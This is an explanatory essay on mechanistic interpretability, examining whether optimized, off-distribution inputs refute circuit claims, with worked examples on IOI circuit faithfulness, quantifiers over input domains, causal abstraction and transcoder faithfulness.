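# Whether an unnatural, off-distribution counterexample refutes a neural network mechanism claim

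## What is a mechanism claim, and what is an unnatural counterexample?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules from the trained network. Its findings are mechanism claims, which are statements that a network produces a behaviour by particular internal steps or parts. Researchers usually check a mechanism claim on natural data, meaning inputs from the distribution that supplied the training or test examples. A computer search can often find a strange input, unlike any natural one, on which the described steps no longer match what the network does. It is not obvious what such an input refutes, because that depends on details that many mechanism claims leave out.

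A mechanism claim goes further than a claim about behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks (networks that read their input one step at a time) that all got every answer right. Ten of them needed two components to carry the variable on which the task depends, nineteen needed three and one needed four, a difference that could not be learned from the answers alone.

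### Weights, activations and circuits

A network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input, so they change with the input. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. Most language models are transformers. A transformer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process each position separately.

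A circuit is a subset of these parts that researchers claim carries out a given task. One much-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model should complete the sentence with the recipient's name.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of finding a circuit. Before looking inside the network, researchers choose a task and a dataset on which the network performs it. They divide the network into parts, typically attention heads and perceptron layers, and interfere with the parts to see which ones the network needs for the task. They then guess the role of each remaining part and test the guess with further experiments, often over several rounds. Finally, they check the whole circuit for faithfulness (how closely it matches the full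 network), minimality (whether it contains unnecessary parts) and completeness (whether it misses parts that matter).

### Ablation and the usual test

To check faithfulness, researchers ablate, or disable, everything outside the circuit and see whether the circuit alone still behaves like the full network. Zero ablation sets the activations outside the circuit to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces them with activations from a run on a second prompt, called the corrupted input, while the circuit processes the original prompt.

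The choice matters because an ablation can push a network into an abnormal state even when the input is unchanged. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the common objection to zero ablation that zero may be a value the part never took during training.

With the ablation in place, the researcher compares two outputs. For language models a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

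$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero when the circuit's probabilities $Q$ for each next token $t$ equal the network's probabilities $P$, and which grows as the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the network favours. If the network is all but certain of one token and the circuit gives that token one chance in a hundred, the divergence is about 4.6 (with natural logarithms).

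The last step is to combine the comparisons into a score for the whole dataset. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write this score as $F_D(M,C)$, where $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit and $D$ the dataset. The score is usually an average, which can hide large divergences on individual prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, took a published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small and measured the divergence on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The mean was 5.15 and the largest value 14.64. The clean prompt in that worst pair was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's most likely continuation was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them".

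That prompt is a counterexample if the claim was that the circuit always matches the model. But it is an ordinary sentence from the same template as the others, and the researchers found it by sampling. Unnatural counterexamples usually come from a different procedure.

### How a search finds an unnatural input

An optimized input is the result of a search that tries to make some chosen quantity as large as possible. For images the standard method is gradient ascent. The search starts from a photograph or from random noise and computes, for every pixel, how much the quantity $J$ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then shifts all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases $J$, and repeats:

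$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,\nabla_x J(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Researchers have long used this to see what a neuron responds to, with the neuron's activation as $J$. To attack a mechanism claim, they can let $J$ be the mismatch between explanation and network, for instance the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

Text can't be optimized by taking small steps along a gradient, because a token cannot become slightly more like another token. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the usual solution, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which comes from work on prompts that get around a model's safety training. The method writes each token as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement would help. The search picks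 a position at random, samples replacements from the most promising tokens, runs the network on each resulting prompt to get the true value, keeps the best prompt and repeats. *ADAPT* compares several such methods on prompts of about ten tokens, and a run took around 80 seconds on one graphics processor.

$J$ does not reward resemblance to real data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, and a person would write hardly any of them, so an unconstrained search is unlikely to end at a natural sentence. The same happens with images. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), unconstrained optimization inevitably produces images that do not resemble natural ones, because the search soon leaves the network's training domain, and networks behave unpredictably outside it. Researchers can constrain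 the search. For example, in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) reward prompts for fluency as well as for their effect. How tight such constraints should be is disputed.

An unnatural counterexample is an input that is unlike the natural data and for which the explanation's prediction differs from the network's behavior by more than the claim allows. Whether an input is unnatural doesn't depend on whether an optimizer found it, because a person can type gibberish and an optimizer restricted to ordinary sentences will return an ordinary sentence.

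### The form of a mechanism claim

"More than the claim allows" presupposes that the claim allows something definite. Hadad and colleagues give a definition in which it does. They count a circuit $C$ of a network $G$ as robust over a set of inputs $\mathcal{Z}$ if

$$\forall z\in\mathcal{Z}:\quad \lVert f_C(z\mid \overline{C}=\alpha)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta .$$

This means that for every input $z$ in the set, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most $\delta$ when the parts outside the circuit are fixed at the values $\alpha$. The set consists of all points within a stated distance of some reference inputs.

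We can turn the definition into a template for any mechanism claim by adding more detail about what the parts are supposed to do. Here is one way to fill it in for an invented claim, "this network outputs the largest number in a list by attending to it."

| Slot | What belongs there | The invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Network | the trained model in question | a transformer with one attention head, trained on lists of four different whole numbers from 0 to 63 |
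| Explanation | the parts and steps that do the work | the head gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output |
| Claimed domain | the inputs that the claim covers | lists of four different whole numbers from 0 to 63 |
| Quantifier | every input, most inputs, the average or some | every list |
| Tolerance | the largest mismatch that still counts as agreement | the largest number gets more than half of the attention, and the head alone gives the network's top answer |
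| Permitted ablations | how a tester may disable the other parts | mean ablation of everything outside the head |

Now suppose that the head gives each number 2.5 times the attention weight of the number one below it, regardless of their positions in the list. The weights over a list add up to one. Among lists of four different numbers, the largest number gets the least attention when the numbers are consecutive, such as 38, 39, 40, 41. Even then it gets $1/(1+0.4+0.16+0.064)$, or about 62% of the attention, so the claim in the table holds for all 15,249,024 lists that it covers.

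A search over lists with repeated numbers finds 40, 40, 40, 41. Each 40 has 0.4 times the weight of the 41, so the three together have 1.2 times its weight. The 41 gets 45% of the attention, the 40s get 55%, and the network outputs 40. No training list contained a repeated number. If the third row of the table had read "all lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63" (16,777,216 lists), it would have included this one. The one-sentence version of the claim is consistent with either wording of that row.

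*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies transformers that output the largest of four numbers. It uses four because that is the longest list for which a brute-force proof remains feasible. Such a proof is not feasible for large language models, so anyone making a mechanism claim about them has to choose the domain it covers.

Published results show that the other slots matter a lot too. Domain matters even within natural data. Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that IOI circuits for GPT-2 small gave the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it gets wrong. The permitted ablations also affect the result. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran their IOI test on the same circuit with corrupted prompts that mentioned the same place and object as the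 clean ones, as in the circuit's original tests, the mean divergence dropped from 5.15 to 0.59. Tolerance can decide how large a circuit is. *Same behavior, different mechanism* defines circuit size as the smallest number of components whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold can enlarge the circuit but never shrink it.

### What published claims leave unstated

Few mechanism claims reach readers fully specified. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote two typical ones: a neuron "fires for the Golden Gate Bridge", and a circuit "implements a comparison operator". Neither phrase includes a domain or a quantifier, though the original papers may add them in their methods sections. From the first phrase alone, a reader can't tell whether the neuron fires for every mention of the bridge or for most, or whether it fires only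 in English prose or also when the name appears in a string of random tokens.

Researchers often name a task instead of specifying the domain of their claim. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes this habit because examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms, which a single circuit then lumps together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers who speak of "the circuit" for a task may similarly overlook equally valid circuits that other prompts or input distributions would have produced. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) ask researchers to state which circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

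It is harder to establish how common the omissions are. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten hand-picked papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, looked at 185 claims from 50 papers and judged about half to be worded more strongly than the method supported. Language models did most of that labelling, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a verdict on the findings. Both audits concern causal wording and did not count missing domains or quantifiers, so they are only indirect evidence that these are often omitted. Lan and colleagues suggest that every study report its interventions, thresholds, datasets and code. Those details would fill most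 of the form, but not the entry for the quantifier.

### Two positions

When a claim leaves its domain and quantifier open, people who meet an unnatural counterexample can react in two quite different ways.

Some hold that a mechanism is a fact about the network. The same weights process a newspaper article and a string of gibberish, so a correct account of what those weights do should fit both. On this view, the claim that a network finds the largest number by attending to it is wrong if the network does something else on the input 40, 40, 40, 41. Any failing input counts, however odd it looks and however hard it was to find. Sharkey and colleagues lean this way in defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", although their definition also accepts other practical uses of that knowledge. Uit de Bos and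 Garriga-Alonso hold that a circuit must describe the network's behaviour on all inputs if it is to support guarantees or safety-critical uses.

Others reply that the claim was about normal operation. A mechanic's explanation of how a petrol engine works isn't wrong because the engine behaves differently with seawater in the tank. Ordinary practice in circuit research fits this reading, since researchers choose a task and a dataset at the outset and measure faithfulness on that dataset. An unnatural input may show something about how the network extrapolates beyond its training, but it lies outside what they set out to explain.

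Even if the two sides agree on every measurement in the invented case, including the 45% of attention on the 41, they disagree about whether the claim "this network outputs the largest number in a list by attending to it" covers that list.

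## Which claims does a single failing input contradict?

Suppose both sides agree that the invented claim's domain is all 16,777,216 lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The list 40, 40, 40, 41 is then a failing input, because it belongs to the domain and the mismatch exceeds the tolerance. Whether it contradicts the claim still depends on the quantifier. Under the example's attention rule, the largest number gets less than half of the attention only when the other three entries all equal the number one below it. There are 63 such combinations, each in four orders, so 252 lists fail, or about one in 67,000. The claim "The head attends mostly to the largest number on every list" is therefore false, but it would be true if "every list" were replaced with "at least 99.99% of lists" or "some lists".

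Write $m(x)$ for the mismatch between explanation and network on input $x$, $\delta$ for the tolerance and $X$ for the claimed domain. A claim about an average or a percentile also needs a probability distribution over $X$, because someone has to say how often each input occurs. There are five common readings:

| Reading | Formula | What one failing input does |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $\forall x\in X:\ m(x)\le\delta$ | contradicts the claim |
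| The average | $\mathbb{E}_x[m(x)]\le\delta$ | raises the average by at most its probability times its mismatch |
| A percentile | $\Pr_x[m(x)\le\delta]\ge q$ | uses up its own probability from the allowance $1-q$ |
| "Normally" | $\forall x\in N:\ m(x)\le\delta$, where $N$ is the set of normal inputs | contradicts the claim only if it belongs to $N$ |
| Some inputs | $\exists x\in X:\ m(x)\le\delta$ | nothing, unless every other input fails too |

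One study can use several of these. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI circuit, tested it in three ways. The faithfulness test averaged the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the recipient's name minus its score for the giver's. The mean was 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that.

Their completeness test required that removing any subset of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model leave the two performing alike. Random subsets gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search that added heads one at a time to maximize the discrepancy found values of up to 3.09. Most of the subsets it found mixed heads from several categories and had no obvious meaning, much as optimized inputs often look like gibberish. They still counted against completeness because the requirement covered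 every subset, including those with no obvious meaning.

Under the minimality test, a head belonged in the circuit if there was at least one set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. Sets without that effect would not count against the head, however many there were.

### How far one input can move an average

Let the failing input have probability $p$ and mismatch $L$, and let $A$ be the average mismatch over all other inputs. Since $A$ cannot be negative, the overall average is

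$$(1-p)A+pL \;=\; A+p(L-A)\;\le\; A+pL .$$

An input with probability 0.000001 and a mismatch of 40 raises the average mismatch by at most 0.00004. If the tolerance is 0.5 and the other inputs average 0.3, the claim still holds, and it would hold even with about 5,000 more such failures. If a fixed set of templates generates the data, a string of random tokens has probability zero, so no finite mismatch on it changes the average.

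In practice, researchers also usually read such claims as being about an average. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) averages the KL divergence over a dataset, which it treats as a finite sample for estimating an expectation over the whole population. Formal theory also allows other statistics. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) includes one definition based on the maximum distance between two causal models and another based on the expected distance. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) leaves both the distribution and the statistic open, with expected value as one option.

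The bound protects an average claim only if $L$ is moderate. A KL divergence has no upper limit, and ratios can be worse. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) computed the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers on each IOI prompt, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. One prompt at 50,000% among a thousand would raise the mean by about 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had avoided this by averaging the circuit's and the model's logit differences before dividing, which gave 87%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave a substantially higher figure for the same circuit.

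Such outliers may be weak evidence about the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced them to the denominator of the error score, the size of the model's own response to a prompt. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, the score reached about 20, where 0 is perfect. Extreme scores usually came from prompts to which the model barely responded, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. An input can therefore fail by the ratio but pass by the difference, so anyone making a claim has to specify which measure its tolerance applies to.

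Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. If a circuit overshoots the model's logit difference by 3 on half of the prompts and undershoots it by 3 on the other half, its average logit difference equals the model's. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread across prompts and concluded that the IOI circuit is faithful on average "but not for many single data points". They ask researchers to report the worst case as well.

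### Three circuits on their worst inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did that in July 2024 for three published circuits in small models. The IOI circuit and a greater-than circuit are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third circuit is in a four-layer attention-only transformer and predicts the next parameter to be described in a Python function's docstring. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacements (the corrupted inputs of resample ablation) and computed the KL divergence for all million pairs. They repeated the test with replacements matched to the inputs as in the circuits' original tests.

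| Circuit | Replacements | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | crossed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | crossed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | crossed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With crossed replacements and a tolerance of 10, the IOI circuit passes the average claim, with 5.15, and the 99th-percentile claim, with 9.25, but fails the universal claim because at least one pair reached 14.64. The greater-than circuit passes the first two and shows no failure of the third. A tolerance of 10 is very lenient, since it allows the circuit to give a name a probability of 1 in 22,000 when the network is almost certain of that name. But the pattern also holds with matched replacements and a stricter tolerance of 1, where the IOI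 circuit still passes on average and fails on its worst pair, while the greater-than circuit never exceeds 0.60. Because these maxima come from a sample, they can refute a universal claim but can't establish one.

The failing IOI prompts are all ordinary. The templates draw on eight objects (a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack). Six of the ten worst crossed pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, as in "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The other four, including the worst, involve a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on the romantic ones in the highest percentiles, but it also did badly on some other combinations of object and place. They suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but they did not identify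 those parts.

The other two circuits fail differently. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs used the same replacement function, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit answered "file" although the original prompt did not contain the word. The greater-than circuit does worst when the year in the prompt ends in a high number, such as 94, and the replacement year ends in 01. This was predictable, because few two-digit endings are higher than 94 and almost all are higher than 01.

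A defender of the IOI circuit can object that crossing is stricter than the tests the circuit was built to pass. Those tests changed only the names, whereas crossing can give the ablated parts activations from a sentence about a different place and object. A single failure would contradict the claim that the circuit matches the model for every combination of input and replacement, but nobody had made that claim.

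Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply in an appendix. The published explanation says that some heads identify names, others detect duplicates and others suppress them. None of this depends on the place or the object, so the information that crossing removes isn't needed for the task. The sentences still follow the same narrow template. With matched replacements, the worst IOI pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

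The reply is only partly convincing for the crossed pairs, because resample ablation also inserts information from the second sentence. In eight of the ten worst crossed IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them". In the worst pair, that word sensibly continues the replacement sentence, in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone. The printed outputs also fit the crossed divergences poorly. In the remaining two pairs, the circuit ranked the correct name first, which would normally mean a divergence of 1 or 2, but the table gives more than 13.

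The matched pairs are better evidence. The circuit named the giver instead of the recipient in all ten that the paper lists as the worst. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob are at the house and Jacob gives someone a necklace, and the circuit answered "Jacob". The place and object were the same in both sentences, so crossing can't explain the error, and the circuit is supposed to tell the two people apart. Seven of these ten prompts again involve a kiss or a necklace. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still cites the study in 2026 as evidence that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on benign inputs.

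### What a sample can bound

No sample can show that a universal claim is true of a domain larger than the sample, but a fairly small one can support a percentile claim. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula for this. Draw $n$ independent pairs, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the value at position $\lceil (q+\epsilon)n\rceil$, where $q$ is the percentile of interest and $\epsilon$ a safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true percentile is

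$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (q+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\ n,\ q\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k;n,q)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $q$.

For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, 1,736 draws give 99% confidence. The bound is then the 1,728th divergence in ascending order, which is the ninth largest. We expect about 17 draws to lie above the true 99th percentile, and the bound is too low only if eight or fewer do, which happens about 1% of the time. The million crossed pairs do not meet the theorem's conditions, since each input appears in a thousand of them. Conservatively counting them as 1,000 independent draws gives about 93% confidence at the same margin.

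Because the theorem assumes nothing about the network, it holds for any circuit and any mismatch measure, but it gives no bound for inputs that the sampling procedure never produces. The percentile and the confidence are both probabilities under the sampled distribution, so changing the network's behaviour on every sentence outside the templates would change neither number. The IOI templates contain only eight objects, so the bound does not cover a sentence about giving someone a bicycle, let alone a string of random tokens. Even within the templates, it does not limit the mismatch on the worst 1% of pairs.

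### Agreement with high probability

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, build a probability into the definition of an explanation. They treat an explanation as a readable program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. Two of their four axioms compare the program's intermediate results with the network's. One runs the program from the start, and the other gives each step the network's own state as its input. The remaining two axioms substitute the program's steps for parts of the network and check whether the output stays the same. All four have the form

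$$\forall i:\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{step } i \text{ agrees with the network on } x\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

Every step must pass, but a step passes if it agrees on most inputs drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Palumbo and colleagues describe agreement on every input as ideal but "much too strong in practice".

Agreement here is either yes or no, so the mismatch on any input is at most 1, and one input can't add more than its own probability to the average mismatch. If the allowed average is 0.01, an optimized input with probability 0.000001 accounts for only a ten-thousandth of it, however badly the explanation fails on that input. The drawback is that the result depends on what counts as agreement. In one case study, a small transformer decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be satisfied. The first step of the explanation matched the network on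 every test formula when "a or b" and "b or a" counted as the same clause, but $\varepsilon$ rose to 0.849 when order mattered.

Palumbo and colleagues report $\varepsilon$ as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so even the perfect match, with no failures among some 80,000 test formulas, gave an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0000374 rather than zero. A single failing formula outside the test set would be consistent with that result and with the axiom.

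A failure can also violate one axiom but not another. For the network's second step, one version of the explanation had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.182 on internal states and 0.0128 on outputs. A simpler version did worse on internal states (0.309) but better on outputs (0.0029). So when the explanation of this step misdescribes the internal state for an input, the answer is often unchanged.

The other case study is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone could test them all and state the claim without a probability. Larger domains would need proofs that cover whole regions of inputs at once.

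### What "normally" has to specify

A reader will probably take the unqualified sentence "this head copies names" to mean that the head normally copies names. Such statements are common in ordinary language. For example, "dogs have four legs" is still true even though some dogs have three, and people who say it don't have a percentage in mind.

This makes "normally" the hardest of the five readings to refute. One failing input refutes a universal claim, and failures with enough total weight refute an average or percentile claim. But a defender of "normally" can call each failing input abnormal and remove it from $N$. If $N$ shrinks to just the inputs on which the explanation works, the claim is true of any circuit, even one chosen at random.

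A reasonable-looking definition of $N$ can come close to this, though hardly anyone would define $N$ that way openly. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates of the same task. For subject–verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They propose defining a task as the set of samples that engage the same circuit, which may help researchers who want to steer a model by changing its circuits. Using this definition to set the domain of a mechanism claim would be nearly circular, because an input that relies on other parts of the network would not belong to the task.

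People can also disagree about whether the same sentence is normal. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso describe the parts that seem to respond to romantic objects as "dormant in normal contexts", although a kiss is a normal thing to mention in English. Wang and colleagues tried prompts that name the recipient twice, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary IOI prompts. Some of the circuit's heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the original templates, and Wang and colleagues treat these prompts as beyond the scope of their analysis. The prompts are natural English but lie outside the data on which the circuit was found, so a claim about what the model "normally" does could include them or leave them out.

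To be testable, the claim needs a rule for membership of $N$ that a critic can apply before comparing the explanation with the network. "Sentences that these 15 templates can produce" is such a rule, and so is "sentences from this corpus". It also needs a second quantifier, because "normally" leaves open whether all normal inputs must agree or only most. One version is

$$\Pr\big[m(x)\le\delta \;\big|\; x\in N\big]\ \ge\ q .$$

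Once someone has specified $N$, $q$ and $\delta$, "normally" becomes a percentile claim about a smaller domain, or a universal claim if every normal input must agree. Suppose the IOI claim covers every sentence from the published templates, with matched replacements and a tolerance of 1. The prompt about Stephen, Jacob and the necklace contradicts that claim because its divergence is 7.07. A string of random tokens doesn't, because it isn't in $N$. Whether someone may change $N$ after a failure is a separate question.

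## Can an unnatural input disprove a claim made only about natural data?

If a researcher limits a claim to natural data before anyone looks for failures, an unnatural input can't be an exception to the claim, because an exception has to come from the domain the claim covers. The input can still show that the claim is false, as a puzzle from an online forum illustrates.

### Two inputs that are always equal

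*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a tiny network $M$ with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which is 0 or 1. A middle variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$. Another variable, $X_4$, has no effect on the output. In the data the two inputs are always equal, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur.

The proposed explanation $M^*$ is a chain of three variables in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The explanation would be correct if $Y_1$ stood for $X_1$, but in the puzzle $Y_1$ stands for $X_2$, $Y_2$ for $X_3$, and $Y_3$ for $X_5$. It therefore attributes the network's output to an input that does not affect it.

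One might expect the theory of causal abstraction to catch this mistake, since it compares more than outputs. The tester also forces the middle variable to a chosen value, in both the network and the explanation, and checks that the two still correspond. Let $\tau$ translate the network's variables into the explanation's, so that $\tau(x_1,\dots,x_5)=(x_2,x_3,x_5)$. For every intervention $i$ on the middle variable, the requirement is

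$$\forall (x_1,x_2)\in\{(0,0),(1,1)\}:\quad \tau\big(M_i(x_1,x_2)\big)=M^*_i(x_2).$$

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Middle variable | Network, translated | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | left alone | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (1,1) | left alone | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| (0,0) | forced to 1 | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,1) | forced to 0 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| (1,0) | left alone | (0,1,1) | (0,0,0) |

The wrong explanation passes every test that uses the data and fails only on the last row, whose input never occurs. The post argues that the definition in *Causal Abstraction* has the same problem. Restricting the translation wouldn't obviously help. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that most researchers use linear translations, although the definition does not require them. But the translation in the puzzle is already linear, since it picks out three of the five variables.

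The post argues that an explanation can be inadequate even if it agrees with the network on both inputs that exist, because mechanistic interpretability aims to learn how a network computes its outputs. Someone who discovers that a network adds its two inputs can predict its output for pairs nobody has tried. For (1,0), the network gives 1, but someone who believes that $X_2$ drives the output will predict 0.

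Commenters raised two further objections. One was that no explanation is guaranteed to hold outside its domain. For any explanation that fits a network on inputs 1 to $n$, we can build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but gives an output the explanation doesn't predict on input $n+1$. The post's author agreed and found this unsurprising, since nobody can extrapolate without assumptions, and suggested that the field work out which assumptions would make its methods reasonable.

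But this objection describes a different situation from the puzzle. In the second network, a new rule takes over at input $n+1$, so the explanation may have been right about inputs 1 to $n$. In the puzzle, the output copies $X_1$ at (1,0) just as it does at (1,1), so the explanation was already wrong at (1,1). A failure outside the domain is therefore evidence about the domain only if the network works the same way in both places, which someone has to check by tracing the failure inside the network.

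The other commenter defended explanations with a narrow scope. Networks often learn mechanisms that work with high probability on typical inputs but break on inputs an adversary can easily construct, and explaining the typical case is useful. Such an explanation should state its conditions, which in the puzzle would be $x_1=x_2$. The author replied that adding this condition makes the explanation's predictions correct but does not make it a good account of the mechanism, because the explanation is still that the output comes from $X_2$.

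### Predicting an output and naming its cause

The commenter and the author were defending different claims. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output, $g(x)$ for the explanation's, and $N$ for the natural data. An output claim says

$$g(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in N .$$

A causal claim about an input variable $X_i$ also says what would happen if that variable alone had a different value $v$:

$$g(x_{i\to v})=f(x_{i\to v})\quad\text{for all }x\in N .$$

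Here $x_{i\to v}$ is the input $x$ with only the $i$th variable changed to $v$. Both claims are about natural inputs, but $x_{i\to v}$ need not be natural. For example, changing only $X_2$ in (1,1) gives (1,0), which isn't in the data. So the claim "On natural data, $X_2$ determines the output" has a consequence for an input outside the data, and checking that consequence doesn't require extending the claim beyond what it says.

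Philosophers of science have long used this idea to separate causes from mere correlates. Hitchcock and Woodward hold that explanatory generalizations let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They have in mind an idealized manipulation that affects the outcome only through the variable in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws* give James Woodward's conditions for such a manipulation, including that it be statistically independent of the outcome's other causes. In the puzzle, a tester can meet that condition only by breaking the equality of $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the unnatural input is the ordinary controlled experiment for this claim.

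One such input may not settle everything. With two binary inputs, exactly four rules fit the data:

| Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $X_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy $X_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either input is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the network outputs 1 on (1,0), $X_2$ alone does not determine its output. $X_2$ may still play a part, because the network could be following the third rule, which depends on $X_2$. Only the input (0,1) distinguishes that rule from the first.

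The third rule can also mislead a careful tester. If both inputs start at 1, switching off either one alone leaves the output at 1, so neither input seems to matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of tests that change one thing and watch the outcome, because they can miss some causes entirely when several are each sufficient.

### Explanations that are right about outputs and wrong about causes

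The puzzle depends on a perfect correlation between two inputs, which real data rarely contains. Researchers have found the same kind of mistake in small networks using other methods.

Several of these cases involve a transcoder, a stand-in for one layer of a network. Researchers train it to reproduce the layer's output from the layer's input while keeping as few as possible of its own parts, called features, active at once. They then study the features in place of the layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The layer computes

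$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On randomly generated inputs, the transcoder recovered almost exactly these two features per input. Olah then made one particular input $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$ account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an additional feature that responds to $p$ and outputs $p$:

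$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x-b).$$

The layer has no such step. The transcoder memorized $p$ because training penalized active features, and using one feature for $p$ incurs a smaller penalty than using three.

Suppose that the extra feature handles $p$ by itself, with $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. On $p$ it correctly gives (1, 1, 1) for the first three outputs. If the first input is lowered to 0.9, the layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it makes each output depend on all three inputs. This slightly different input shows that the explanation was wrong about $p$, which is a common input in the data.

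Olah's proposed remedy fits this diagnosis by requiring the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature but left a few others slightly wrong. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. He also expects an exact match to be undesirable in real networks, where a layer stores more features than it has neurons, which adds some clutter to the Jacobian.

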